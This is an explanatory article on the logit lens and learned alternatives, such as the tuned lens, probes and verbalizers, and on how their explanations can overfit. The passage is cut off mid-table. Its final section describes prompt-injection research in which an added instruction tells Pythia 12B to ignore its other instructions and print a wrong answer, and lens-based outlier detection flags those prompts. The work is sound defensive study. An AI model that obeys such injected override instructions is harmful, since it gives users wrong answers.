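# Learned alternatives to the logit lens and how their explanations can overfit

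## How a hidden state is read, and what the logit lens shows

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers, and between layers it holds long lists of numbers, called hidden states, that people can't read directly. The logit lens takes a hidden state from the middle of the model and sends it straight to the output stage, which turns it into a ranking of possible next words. The method needs no training and often gives readable results, but it gives nonsense on some models and in many early layers. Researchers have since built more expressive tools that learn a correction before reading the hidden state, split it into learned components, or describe it in sentences. Because these tools can produce a wider range of explanations, they can also produce ones that reflect their own training or their user's choices rather than anything in the hidden state.

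### From tokens to a probability for the next word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, the OpenAI model on which the logit lens was first demonstrated, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first replaces each token with a vector, a list of d numbers, where d is often several thousand. Its layers then update these vectors.

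Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, set out the arithmetic. Each layer contains an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both add their output to the vector they received:

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ

Here ℓ is the layer number. The running vector h is the residual stream, and its value at one layer and one token position is called a hidden state, or activation. Each layer only adds to this vector, so the hidden state at any layer equals the original token vector plus everything the layers up to that point have added. According to *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a study of Anthropic's Claude models, the hidden state encodes little more than the identity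 of the token at that position at the first layer, and a prediction of the next token at the last layer.

Getting that prediction out takes three operations. A final normalisation rescales the vector to a standard size. The unembedding matrix W_U, which has one row for each token in the vocabulary, then gives every token a score: multiply the token's row by the vector, entry by entry, and add up the products. These scores are the logits that give the lens its name. Softmax, the last operation, turns the scores s into probabilities that sum to 1:

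p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

Written together, the model's output is softmax(W_U norm(h_final)).

### The logit lens

The logit lens applies the same three operations to a hidden state from an earlier layer:

LogitLens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ))

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in a 2020 blog post about GPT-2. Using it to decode GPT-2's layers gives a series of distributions that move more or less steadily towards the final answer.

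In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) derive the logit lens from the formula for the model's exact output. The final state equals the current state h_ℓ plus the updates from all remaining layers, so the exact output is softmax(W_U norm(h_ℓ + remaining updates)). The logit lens sets the remaining updates to zero. This approximation is good when those updates are small or sharpen a prediction that is already in place, but poor when the later layers still have to change how the state encodes information.

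Researchers usually display the results as a grid, with layers on one axis and token positions on the other, and print the top token in each cell with its probability or rank. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such tools to non-specialists, warns against reading too much into a cell. Later layers may overwrite a token that ranks first at layer 10, and information that the model uses in later layers may never appear among the top tokens.

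The grid has nonetheless revealed things that the final output alone could not show. Halawi and colleagues (2023) gave models a few worked examples containing wrong answers before asking a question. Predictions read from earlier layers were often less affected by the wrong examples than the model's final output was. Belrose and colleagues later extended this work.

### When layers use different coordinates

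A small example shows how the logit lens goes wrong. Take a model with three tokens in its vocabulary and hidden states of two numbers, and leave out the normalisation. The rows of its unembedding matrix are:

- France: (1, 0)
- Paris: (0, 1)
- the: (−1, −1)

Suppose the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and a middle layer has already computed the right answer, but the model stores "France" as (0, 2) at this depth. The later layers use this encoding, and before the output they add (2, −2), which brings the state to (2, 0).

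The logit lens skips that last update. It multiplies (0, 2) by each row and gets a score of 0 for "France", 2 for "Paris" and −2 for "the". The exponentials are 1, 7.39 and 0.14, which sum to about 8.52, so "Paris" gets a probability of 7.39 / 8.52, or about 87%, and "France" gets about 12%. The same arithmetic on the final state (2, 0) gives "France" about 87%.

Someone studying the grid could mistake the wrong reading for a finding and conclude that the city dominates at this depth and the country appears only later, when the country was there all along in other coordinates. With tens of thousands of tokens and thousands of dimensions, the error more often looks like gibberish, because a state in unfamiliar coordinates scores highest against whichever row happens to point in a similar direction, and that row will usually belong to an unrelated token.

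Training scores only a model's final prediction, so nothing directly requires the middle layers to use the same coordinates as the output. Neighbouring layers do tend to use similar coordinates, because each layer adds to the representation it receives, and a small addition changes little. This is why the logit lens tends to work near the top of the model. In earlier layers, the representation may be rotated, shifted or stretched relative to the final layer, according to the documentation for *Tuned Lens*, a software package from the AI research organisations FAR and EleutherAI.

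How much this matters depends on the model. Belrose and colleagues report that the logit lens fails to give plausible predictions for GPT-Neo, an open family of models, and for BLOOM, a multilingual one. For GPT-Neo, nostalgebraist tried a repair in 2021 that passes the state through the model's last layer before unembedding it. Even so, on the passage that Belrose and colleagues print, the 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-Neo gives nothing interpretable before layer 21. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and the smallest of Meta's OPT models, the top token is often the input token at that position rather than a plausible continuation. The same formula can therefore return a guess about the next word in one model and repeat the current word in another, and the user cannot tell from the grid which it has done.

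Belrose and colleagues trace the logit lens's problems to two sources. First, the later layers may add an amount to the hidden state that is far from zero on average across texts. Leaving it out gives the unembedding a kind of vector that it doesn't normally receive. Second, the way the numbers in a hidden state vary together drifts gradually with depth and often changes sharply at the final layer. A few entries with very large variance add to the problem. In Pythia 12B, the largest of a family of open models built for research, two such entries appear at layer 4 and dominate every comparison between layers unless one removes them.

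To say how far a lens is from the model's real output, researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For the model's distribution P and the lens's distribution Q, it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ_v P(v) log( P(v) / Q(v) )

where the sum runs over every token v in the vocabulary. The value is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as Q gives low probability to tokens that P favours. With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. In the example above, the divergence from the model's final output to the lens's reading is about 2.2 bits. The order of the two distributions matters, since swapping P and Q generally changes the value.

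Belrose and colleagues used this measure to find a bias in the logit lens that no single grid would show. They averaged the probability that the lens gives each token over a whole body of text, and compared the result with the same average for the final layer. For an unbiased lens the two averages would be equal, even if the lens were often wrong on particular sentences. For GPT-Neo-2.7B the divergence was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By comparison, the divergence between the average final outputs of the smallest and largest Pythia models they tested, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits. So when a token becomes more probable through the layers of a logit lens grid, part of the increase may come from this bias shrinking, which would happen on any text.

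The logit lens is still used despite these faults. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) lists it as a standard readout, with a well-documented failure at middle layers. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) used a learned lens in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* because they needed dependable readings from early layers. The study of Claude models found the logit lens quite useful in practice, though less reliable than its own corrected lens, especially in early layers. But even the corrected lens gave noisy and largely uninterpretable output in roughly the first third of the model. This suggests that coordinates are only part of the problem, and that very early states may hold little that a ranked list of words could express, even after correction.

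### Fitting a readout and checking it

The obvious response to a coordinate mismatch is to learn the conversion from examples. In the toy model, the conversion would be a 2-by-2 matrix that swaps the two numbers, turning (0, 2) into (2, 0). But someone then has to choose what the readout learns to predict and which text it is trained on, and check the result.

The oldest learned readout is the probe, a small model trained to predict one chosen property from hidden states. A linear probe for whether a passage is in French would compute

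probability of French = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

and adjust the weights w and the offset b until its answers match the labels. The labels have to come from somewhere, and Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, point out that every new property needs its own labelled examples. A successful probe shows that one can recover the property from the state. Whether the model uses it is a separate matter, which takes an experiment that alters the state and watches the output.

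The standard way to check that a readout hasn't merely memorised its examples is to test it on held-out texts, which played no part in fitting it. Belrose and colleagues did this for the tuned lens, which learns a translator (a matrix and an offset) for each layer. The check is necessary because a translator has so many adjustable values. Pettyjohn and colleagues count d² + d for a full translator, which is almost 17 million per layer in a model with d = 4,096. A good held-out score means that the readout predicts its training target on new text. It doesn't show whether that target fairly describes the state, and many problems with learned readouts arise because it may not.

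Some methods try to rebuild the hidden state itself, and for them the usual score is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (mean of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (mean of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here ĥ is the rebuilt state, h̄ is the average state over the data, and ‖·‖² is the squared distance. Perfect reconstruction scores 1, and always guessing the average scores 0. For example, the states (0, 2) and (2, 0) have an average of (1, 1), and each lies at squared distance 2 from it. If a method rebuilds them as (0.5, 1.5) and (1.5, 0.5), the squared error is 0.5 each time, so the score is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75.

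### The methods side by side

The readouts differ most in what they can express. A lens can only rank single tokens. The Jacobian lens, which is the corrected lens from the study of Claude models, also ranks tokens, but it first multiplies the state by the average derivative of the model's final states with respect to that state, computed over a thousand prompts. A sparse autoencoder replaces the vocabulary with a dictionary of learned directions, called features, and describes a state as a sum of a few of them. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that both approaches limit the reader to a weighted sum of items from a fixed list. The features also have no names, so a person or another model has to study the texts that activate each feature most strongly and decide what to call it.

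Some methods explain a hidden state in free text rather than with items from a fixed list. Patchscopes inserts the hidden state into a prompt and has a model continue it, usually without any fitting. Decoders such as LatentQA and activation oracles are language models trained to answer questions about hidden states. A natural language autoencoder consists of two language models, one trained to describe a hidden state in words and the other to rebuild the state from that description.

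| Method | Fitted part | Target of the fitting | Data | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | None | None | None | Ranking of tokens |
| Probe | Small classifier | Labels for one chosen property | Hidden states with labels | A value for that property |
| Tuned lens | One translator per layer | The model's own final distribution | Ordinary text, without labels | Ranking of tokens |
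| Jacobian lens | None; an average derivative computed from the model | None | 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text | Ranking of tokens |
| Patchscopes | Normally none | Normally none | A prompt that the user writes | Text that the model generates |
| Sparse autoencoder | Dictionary of features and an encoder | The hidden state itself, rebuilt from few features | Hidden states from a body of text | Active features and their strengths, which still need labels |
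| LatentQA, activation oracles | A language model | Answers known from the source text | Hidden states paired with questions and answers | Answers in free text |
| Natural language autoencoder | Two language models, a describer and a rebuilder | First, summaries of the source text; then the hidden state itself, rebuilt from the description | Hidden states from text resembling pretraining data | Description in free text |

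## What it means for a learned readout to overfit

In machine learning, overfitting usually means that a model fits its training examples closely but does worse on new ones. But a learned readout can do well on new texts and still misrepresent the hidden state. It helps to separate five faults, because a check that detects one often misses the others.

### Five faults, with a small example of each

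The familiar kind of overfitting is fitting chance patterns in the training sample. If we label 100 hidden states of 4,096 numbers each by coin toss, a linear probe can get all 100 labels right because it has far more adjustable weights than there are labels. On new states labeled the same way, it will score about 50%, because the labels are random. We can detect the overfitting from the gap between the two scores.

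A readout can also learn the task, meaning it computes the property itself from other information in the state. Suppose a state stores two facts, a and b, each as 0 or 1, and a researcher wants to know if the model has computed whether they differ. A linear probe can get at most three of the four combinations right. A probe that uses a small network to compute |a − b| gets all four right, even on new data. But that probe makes the comparison itself, and the model may never have made it.

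Some readouts produce answers using facts from their own training. Suppose someone trains a target model to give Sydney as the capital of Australia, then passes its hidden state at the word "Australia" to a verbalizer, a language model that answers questions about hidden states. If the verbalizer picks up only the country's name, it will answer with Canberra, the real capital, instead of Sydney, the answer the target model learned.

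A readout can also go wrong by being fitted to something other than what the state currently contains. Suppose a state encodes only that the text is a weather report, and the model later predicts "rain" after 70% of such states. A readout fitted to the model's final output will assign "rain" a probability of 70%, which is a good forecast even though the state contains nothing about rain.

Finally, a researcher can try many layers or prompts and choose the best one afterwards. If each try has a probability p of hitting the right answer by luck, and the tries are independent, the probability of at least one hit in n tries is

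P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If each of 32 independent guesses has a 10% chance of being correct, the probability that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.9^32 = 0.966. A readout that only guesses will therefore appear to succeed about 97% of the time.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* that evaluations of Patchscopes often insert a state into every layer of the reading model, collect one answer per layer, and count a success if any answer contains the right word. They trained a copy of Llama 3.1 8B, which has 32 layers, on invented people with shuffled attributes. Patchscopes then named the right favourite sport 24% of the time and the right board game 27% of the time. The reading model scored 3% and 0% when it saw only the text. Patchscopes scored 10% or less on the other four attributes. Li and colleagues suspect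 lucky hits, since there are few sports and board games to choose from. This is plausible, because a 1% chance per try gives a 27.5% chance of at least one hit in 32 independent tries. Answers from neighbouring layers are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate per try could be higher.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from the same mistake in neuroscience. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. The 2025 paper repeats the experiment on BERT, an early Google transformer, with random weights. Across 300 sentences from film reviews, some directions in some layers still correlated with whether the review was positive, at the usual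 threshold of p < 0.05. About one test in twenty passes that threshold by chance. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.0016 for 32 layers. A simpler remedy for readouts is to choose the layer on one set of texts and report its score on another.

### Control tasks and selectivity

It is harder to detect when a probe has learned the task itself, because the probe will pass an ordinary test on new data. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by itself. They trained probes to read each word's part of speech, from a set of 45 tags, from its hidden state in ELMo, a 2018 language model that predates the spread of transformers.

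For the control task, they gave each distinct word a random tag and kept it fixed, so that a given word had the same tag in every sentence. These tags have no linguistic meaning. The only way to get them right is to recognise the word and remember its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task:

selectivity = accuracy(real tags) − accuracy(random tags)

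| Probe on ELMo's first layer | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units each | 97.3 | 93.2 | 4.2 |
| Linear, restricted to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units each | 97.2 | 81.7 | 15.4 |

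(Rounding accounts for differences of 0.1.) On the real tags, all six probes score within 0.3 points of one another. On the random tags, their scores range from 64% to 93%. The real-tag scores alone give no reason to prefer one probe to another, even though the large probes could have reached theirs largely by memorizing each word's tag.

All these scores come from sentences outside the training set, but testing on new sentences did not reveal the memorising because many of the same words appear in them, and a probe can reuse the tags it has memorised. Dropout, which switches off some of a network's units at random during training, was the most common way of restraining probes at the time. It did not help either, and lowered the selectivity of the probe with two hidden layers from 4.2 to 3.4.

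The control also changed how ELMo's first two layers compared. A linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but its selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe there relies on it.

If that is right, then selectivity depends on the state as well as the probe, which weakens its use as a measure of the probe alone. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels. Its method, which turns probing into a prompting task, scored 74.48% on random tags, 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other experiments suggested the opposite. Since each random tag is a fixed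 function of the word, any state that preserves the word also preserves the information needed to find its tag. Low selectivity therefore means that the probe could have succeeded by looking words up, but it doesn't show that the probe did so or that the state lacks the property.

High selectivity is also easy to overinterpret. The control task supports the conclusion that memorised word identities cannot explain most of the score, but ruling out other shortcuts requires other controls. In their survey, Barez and colleagues go further and take high selectivity to indicate that the representation "genuinely encodes the target property".

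### The objection from information theory

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, rejected the distinction between reading a property and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label T and a hidden state R, it is

I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

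Here H(T) is the uncertainty about the label before seeing the state, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. We can't calculate H(T | R) directly, but a probe's cross-entropy (the average negative log probability it assigns to the correct labels, in bits) is never below it, apart from sampling error. Subtracting the cross-entropy from H(T) therefore gives a lower bound on the information the state contains about the label, and the probe with the lowest cross-entropy gives the tightest bound. On this view, one should use the strongest probe available, however complex it is.

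The next step is more damaging to probing. A model computes its hidden states from a sentence S and has no other source of information about that sentence's labels. The data-processing inequality, a standard theorem, states that processing can lose information but cannot add any:

I(T; S) ≥ I(T; R)

So the hidden states cannot hold more information about a word's part of speech than the sentence itself. Pimentel and colleagues then assume that no two inputs ever produce the same state. This assumption is mild for vectors of real numbers, though it ignores computers' limited precision. If it holds, one could in principle recover the sentence from the states, so both hold the same information about part of speech. A perfect probe would therefore give the same answer for every model that keeps its inputs distinct, and would measure a fact about English rather than about the model.

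As a substitute for selectivity they propose the gain, which compares the state with a simpler version of itself:

G = I(T; R) − I(T; c(R))

The function c discards the context and keeps only a fixed vector for the word. For English, the uncertainty about the part of speech starts at 3.61 bits. The hidden states of a multilingual BERT reduce it to 0.23 bits, and fastText word vectors, which don't depend on context, reduce it to 0.39. The gain from context is therefore 0.16 bits, or 4.4% of the initial uncertainty. This gain was positive in only five of the eleven languages Pimentel and colleagues tested and slightly negative in the other six, although under the theorem it cannot be negative. They attribute this to the difficulty of fitting probes on limited data, so even their strong probes fell short of the perfect ones assumed in the proof.

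The theorem applies well beyond grammar. With the target model's weights fixed, even its final answer is a function of the input text, so in this sense the text already contains it. But an encrypted letter also contains as much information as the original, and it is much harder to read. Someone inspecting a model wants to know what the model has already computed and whether the result is in a form that later layers could easily use. Pimentel and colleagues accept that ease of extraction is worth studying, but say that it needs a rigorous definition, which they don't attempt.

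### Charging for the probe

At about the same time, Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, proposed one. Imagine that Alice and Bob both have the hidden states, but only Alice has the labels, and she wants to send them to Bob in as few bits as possible. She can use a probe to predict each label and spend very little when the prediction is confident and right. But Bob needs the probe too, so its cost goes on the bill:

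description length = cost of the probe − Σ_i log₂ p(y_i | h_i)

Here h_i is a hidden state and p(y_i | h_i) is the probability that the probe gives to its correct label y_i. One version, the variational code, counts the bits needed to describe the probe's weights. The other, the online code, accounts for the probe indirectly. Alice sends a small block of labels without any probe, she and Bob train the same probe on that block, and she uses it to send the next block. They then retrain on all the labels sent so far, and repeat this until Bob has every label.

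A property that the state presents clearly takes few examples to learn and gives a short code. For example, suppose there are eight yes/no labels and the first two are sent at 1 bit each. If the states make the pattern obvious, and the probe then gives the correct label for each of the other six a probability of 90%, each of those takes −log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.15 bits and the total is about 2.9 bits. If there is no pattern, every label takes 1 bit and the total is 8 bits.

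Voita and Titov repeated the ELMo experiment using the large probe with two hidden layers, one of the least selective in the original study. On ELMo's first layer, it scored 97.5% on real tags and 91.9% on random ones. Although these accuracies differ by about six points, the code for the random tags was more than five times as long as the code for the real ones, at 470 kilobits versus 85 with the variational code and 515 versus 96 with the online code.

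On ELMo's context-free word vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags than for the real ones (96.3% against 93.7%), but the code for the random tags was still longer (267 kilobits against 163). Across the ten probe designs Voita and Titov tried on these vectors, accuracy was higher for the random tags in eight, but the code was shorter for the real tags in all ten.

This answers Pimentel and colleagues without contradicting them. Mutual information limits how far the labels can be compressed, and description length also reflects the effort needed to compress them. Two states can hold the same information and differ greatly in that effort. The measure depends on the family of probes that Alice and Bob agree on beforehand. It also counts only what a probe learns from the labels, so a verbalizer could use knowledge from its earlier training without adding to the description length.

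### Does a more expressive readout deserve less credit?

The general worry about expressive readouts is that they find more but reveal less about the state. As an argument, it runs as follows:

1. A more expressive readout can recover whatever a simpler one can, and more.
2. It is also more likely to succeed when the state does not hold the property in a usable form.
3. A success is evidence about the state only so far as it would have been unlikely without the property there.
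4. Therefore a success by a more expressive readout is weaker evidence about the state.

In principle, more expressive readouts find more when the larger family of probes includes the smaller. How much more depends on the property. For parts of speech, Hewitt and Liang's larger probes gained 0.1 points over a linear one. For the grammatical links between words, the probe with two hidden layers reached 93.9%, against 89.0% for a bilinear probe, the counterpart of a linear probe for pairs of words. The simpler probe may be unable to recover some of what the state holds about sentence structure. With little training data, though, a larger probe may recover less.

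Accuracy on the random tags rose from 71.2% to 92.8% when the probe gained a hidden layer, which supports the claim that more expressive readouts also succeed more often without information from the state. But the linear probe's 71.2% is already high for meaningless labels, so even a simple probe can succeed this way. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives another example, in which linear probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the hidden states of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model. The probes already explained about 45% of the variance when they read the word vectors, before the first layer. A simple probe that scores well on a later layer may therefore be using location information that was already in the word vectors.

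Pimentel and colleagues disagree with the premise about evidence. If the claim is only that the information is present, a powerful probe's success should count fully, because the probe cannot create information about the input. But the premise holds for the claims people usually want to make, which are about what the model has worked out or made easy to use. Suppose a simple probe succeeds 90% of the time when the model has worked out the property and 10% of the time when it hasn't. A success then multiplies the odds that the model has worked it out by 9. If an expressive readout succeeds 99% and 90% of the time in the same two cases, a success multiplies those odds by only 1.1.

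Voita and Titov, however, used one of the most expressive probes in the original study and still separated real tags from random ones, because they measured how much the probe itself contributed. Results from an expressive readout are weaker evidence when nobody has measured this contribution. It is much harder to measure for a verbalizer that writes free text than for a classifier with 45 possible outputs. Li and colleagues conclude that a verbalizer's expressiveness may itself lead to unfaithful explanations.

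### What each check can exclude

Testing on held-out data rules out overfitting to a particular sample, provided the test data is really new. In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave language models long strings of letters generated by artificial random processes that move between hidden conditions. They trained linear probes to recover the probabilities that an ideal observer would assign to those conditions. Because the training and test positions came from the same strings, where neighbouring positions share nearly all their context, they also tested on separate stretches and on entirely new strings. The results were similar except in one family of processes at extreme settings. A readout fitted to the wrong target can still pass all of these tests.

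Controls with random labels rule out only the shortcuts that the researcher built into them, so a probe could still rely on one that nobody thought of. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether a hidden state from a model's step-by-step reasoning will lead to a successful result when inserted elsewhere. A probe's score is the probability that it ranks a successful state above a failed one, so guessing gives 0.5. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting position. One control gives all the states at a position the same random label, to test how much of the score could come from position. Another shuffles the real labels among states at the same position, to test whether the probe can tell successful states from failed ones there. All 50 probes at the main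 layers scored higher than their shuffled-label controls, by an average of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B.

Controls can also show whether a high score comes from picking the best layer, but only if the best layer is picked for the controls too. Balcells and colleagues report peak scores between 0.83 and 0.99, where 1 is a perfect fit. Their probes for shuffled and random targets did very badly at every layer, so picking the best layer cannot explain the high scores.

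A model with random weights tests whether training the model made any difference. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* sets this up as a formal test. Fit the same probe to B randomised copies of the model, and calculate

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the real model) / (B + 1)

With 100 randomised copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. For the sentiment of film reviews, every layer of the real BERT did far better than guessing, yet none was statistically distinguishable from the randomised copies. For parts of speech, only the middle layers were distinguishable. The other layers may still hold part-of-speech information, because much of it is available from the word vectors and survives a pass through random layers. This fits Voita and Titov's figures from a second set of experiments, in which coding parts of speech took 483 kilobits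 from ELMo's word vectors, 273 after a layer with random weights and 209 after the trained layer. About three quarters of the saving came from mixing in context at random. The same test matters for sparse autoencoders, which can find apparently interpretable features in random models. The test cannot show whether a verbalizer is answering from its own knowledge, because that knowledge doesn't depend on the target model's weights.

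An input-only baseline addresses that problem by giving the readout the source text in place of the hidden state. If the baseline does equally well, the original score is no evidence of privileged information, meaning information available from a model's internal states but not from its input or by prompting it. Li and colleagues found that the baseline did equally well on a standard set of factual questions. A tie does not prove that the verbalizer didn't use the state, since the text and the state can both lead to the same answer. The comparison also has to be fair, and Li and colleagues note that counting only answers within the first 20 tokens, as they did, put the wordier text-only model at a disadvantage.

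We need a causal intervention on the state to learn whether the model uses what the readout found, since none of these checks shows that. Balcells and colleagues altered only the part of the state that their probe had identified. The model predicted about as well as before when they put in values that matched the ideal observer's beliefs, but much worse when they put in an unrelated belief. This is good evidence that the model relies on that part of the state.

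Interventions can mislead too. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a tiny network that copies its input X, either 0 or 1, into two units A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Switching off one unit doesn't change the output, because the other still carries the input. The network's ordinary behaviour fits three explanations equally well (the output depends on A, on B, or on both). Forcing A to 1 when the input is 0 changes the output to 1, which shows that A matters, and the same test shows that B does too. In a large network, researchers do not know in advance which interventions will distinguish the possible explanations. The paper also cites Makelov and colleagues (2023), who found that inserting values along a chosen direction can activate a pathway other than the one under study. Even an intervention that avoids this problem tests only the direction or state that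 the researcher changed, so the words a readout attaches to it could still be wrong.

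## The tuned lens and its learned translation for each layer

The tuned lens keeps the logit lens's output step but first corrects each layer's hidden state with a translator learned for that layer. The translator converts the hidden state into the coordinates that the output step uses. Belrose and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and researchers still use it as the baseline for newer lenses.

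### The translator and its training

The formula comes from two changes to the logit lens. The first puts a learned constant vector b_ℓ in place of the remaining layers' updates, which the logit lens sets to zero. This corrects a constant shift but cannot undo a rotation or a stretch, so the second change multiplies the state by a learned d-by-d matrix A_ℓ:

TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ)

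The tuned lens keeps the model's own normalisation and unembedding matrix. A new unembedding for each layer would need one row per vocabulary token, or 50,000 to over 250,000 rows in the models Belrose and colleagues studied, while a translator's matrix has only d rows. When they tried learning new unembeddings, training needed more steps and larger batches, and often led to worse predictions.

To train a translator, one runs the model on ordinary text and records two things at each position: the hidden state at layer ℓ and the model's final distribution over next tokens. The translator's values then change step by step to minimise the average of

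KL(final distribution ‖ TunedLens_ℓ(h_ℓ))

This is a form of distillation, in which one model learns to copy another's full output. The language model's own weights do not change.

Each translator starts as the identity, with A_ℓ = I and b_ℓ = 0, so the tuned lens matches the logit lens before training. Belrose and colleagues trained for 250 steps of 262,144 tokens each, or about 65.5 million tokens. When possible, they used text from the validation set of the model's own pretraining data. Training a full set of translators took under an hour on one machine with eight GPUs.

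### Repairing the France and Paris example

In the earlier example, a middle layer stores "France" as (0, 2), and the logit lens reads this as "Paris" with a probability of 87%. Training starts from that misreading, 2.2 bits away from the model's final output. A matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) swaps the two numbers:

A(0, 2) = (0·0 + 1·2, 1·0 + 0·2) = (2, 0)

The unembedding now gives "France" a score of 2, "Paris" 0 and "the" −2. "France" gets 87%, as in the final output, and the divergence falls to zero. The matrix halfway between the identity and the swap has 0.5 in every entry and turns the state into (1, 1). "France" and "Paris" then get 49% each, and the divergence is 0.47 bits. The loss keeps falling from the identity to the swap, so training can reach the swap without anyone specifying it.

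But a single state does not determine the translator. Rotating the state a quarter-turn clockwise, with rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), also takes (0, 2) to (2, 0). Keeping the identity matrix and adding the offset (2, −2) does the same. The swap and these two alternatives differ on other states. If the layer stores "Paris" as (2, 0), the swap gives (0, 2), which correctly reads as "Paris". The rotation gives (0, −2), which reads as "the", and the offset gives (4, −2), which reads as "France". Training on varied text eliminates the wrong translators only if the text produces states on which they differ from the correct one.

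### What the 2023 experiments found

Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models with up to 20 billion parameters. Their main measure was perplexity, which is 2 raised to the average number of bits of surprise at the actual next token. A perplexity of 8 corresponds to the uncertainty of a choice among eight equally likely tokens. On 16.4 million held-out tokens per model, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity than the logit lens in every model family they tried. It was also much less biased on GPT-Neo-2.7B. On BLOOM, the translators helped both with and without nostalgebraist's earlier fix, which was to keep the model's last layer in the lens.

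Perplexity and bias scores are weak evidence about the hidden state, because the tuned lens is trained to match the model's final predictions, and a close match tends to lower both.

A second set of experiments applied translators to layers and models they had not been trained on. In Pythia 12B, a translator from one layer usually worked on nearby layers with only a modest loss of accuracy. The loss was larger where the two layers' hidden states varied in less similar ways (a rank correlation of −0.78 between loss and similarity). This supports the explanation that coordinates drift gradually with depth. The experiments also applied translators trained on LLaMA 13B to Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it. On conversations, these did not perform significantly differently from translators trained on Vicuna itself. On text resembling LLaMA's training data, their divergence from Vicuna's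 output was at most 0.3 bits per byte higher than that of the Vicuna-trained translators.

The most informative experiments altered the hidden states to test whether the lens relied on properties that predict the model's output without affecting it. Belrose and colleagues searched for the direction whose removal changed the lens's output most, then for the next such direction at right angles to the first, and so on. They removed a direction by replacing the state's value along it with the average over the dataset, since setting it to zero could produce a state unlike any the model normally handles. They then removed the same directions from the model itself and measured the change in its final output.

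At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the two effects had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens's output but a small one on the model's. The researchers also tested whether the two outputs changed in the same way in Pythia 160M, by replacing the part of the state along the ten most important directions with values from another text. At every layer, the tuned lens's predictions shifted somewhat more like the model's than the logit lens's did, though the match was weaker in early layers.

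These are small models, and the advantage is less clear on a larger one. In 2026, Pettyjohn and colleagues reran the first causal test on GPT-2 Small and LLaMA-3-8B, with 16 directions per layer. Removing the lens's directions changed the model's output about a hundred times as much as removing random ones. On GPT-2 Small, the rank correlation was 0.71 for the tuned lens and 0.40 for the logit lens. On LLaMA-3-8B, it was between 0.52 and 0.65 for every lens, including the logit lens. The directions the lenses use therefore affect the larger model's output, but this test gives little reason to prefer a trained lens on that model.

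### Detecting prompt injections

The tuned lens also let researchers repeat some earlier experiments on models where the logit lens fails. Belrose and colleagues used it on BLOOM 560M and two GPT-Neo models to repeat Halawi and colleagues' test, in which the prompt contains wrong worked examples. Accuracy peaked at about 0.40 to 0.45 in an early layer and fell to chance by the last layer.

This suggested that unusual prompts might leave a recognisable trace across the layers. The researchers gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks, with and without an added instruction to ignore all others and print a wrong answer. They recorded the probability of each answer at each layer. An outlier detector, fitted only to normal prompts, then scored how unusual each prompt's sequence of probabilities was. The table gives the probability that a random prompt with the added instruction scores as more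 unusual than a random normal one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The last column is a baseline that uses no lens and measures how far a prompt's hidden state at one middle layer is from those of normal prompts.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Middle-layer distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
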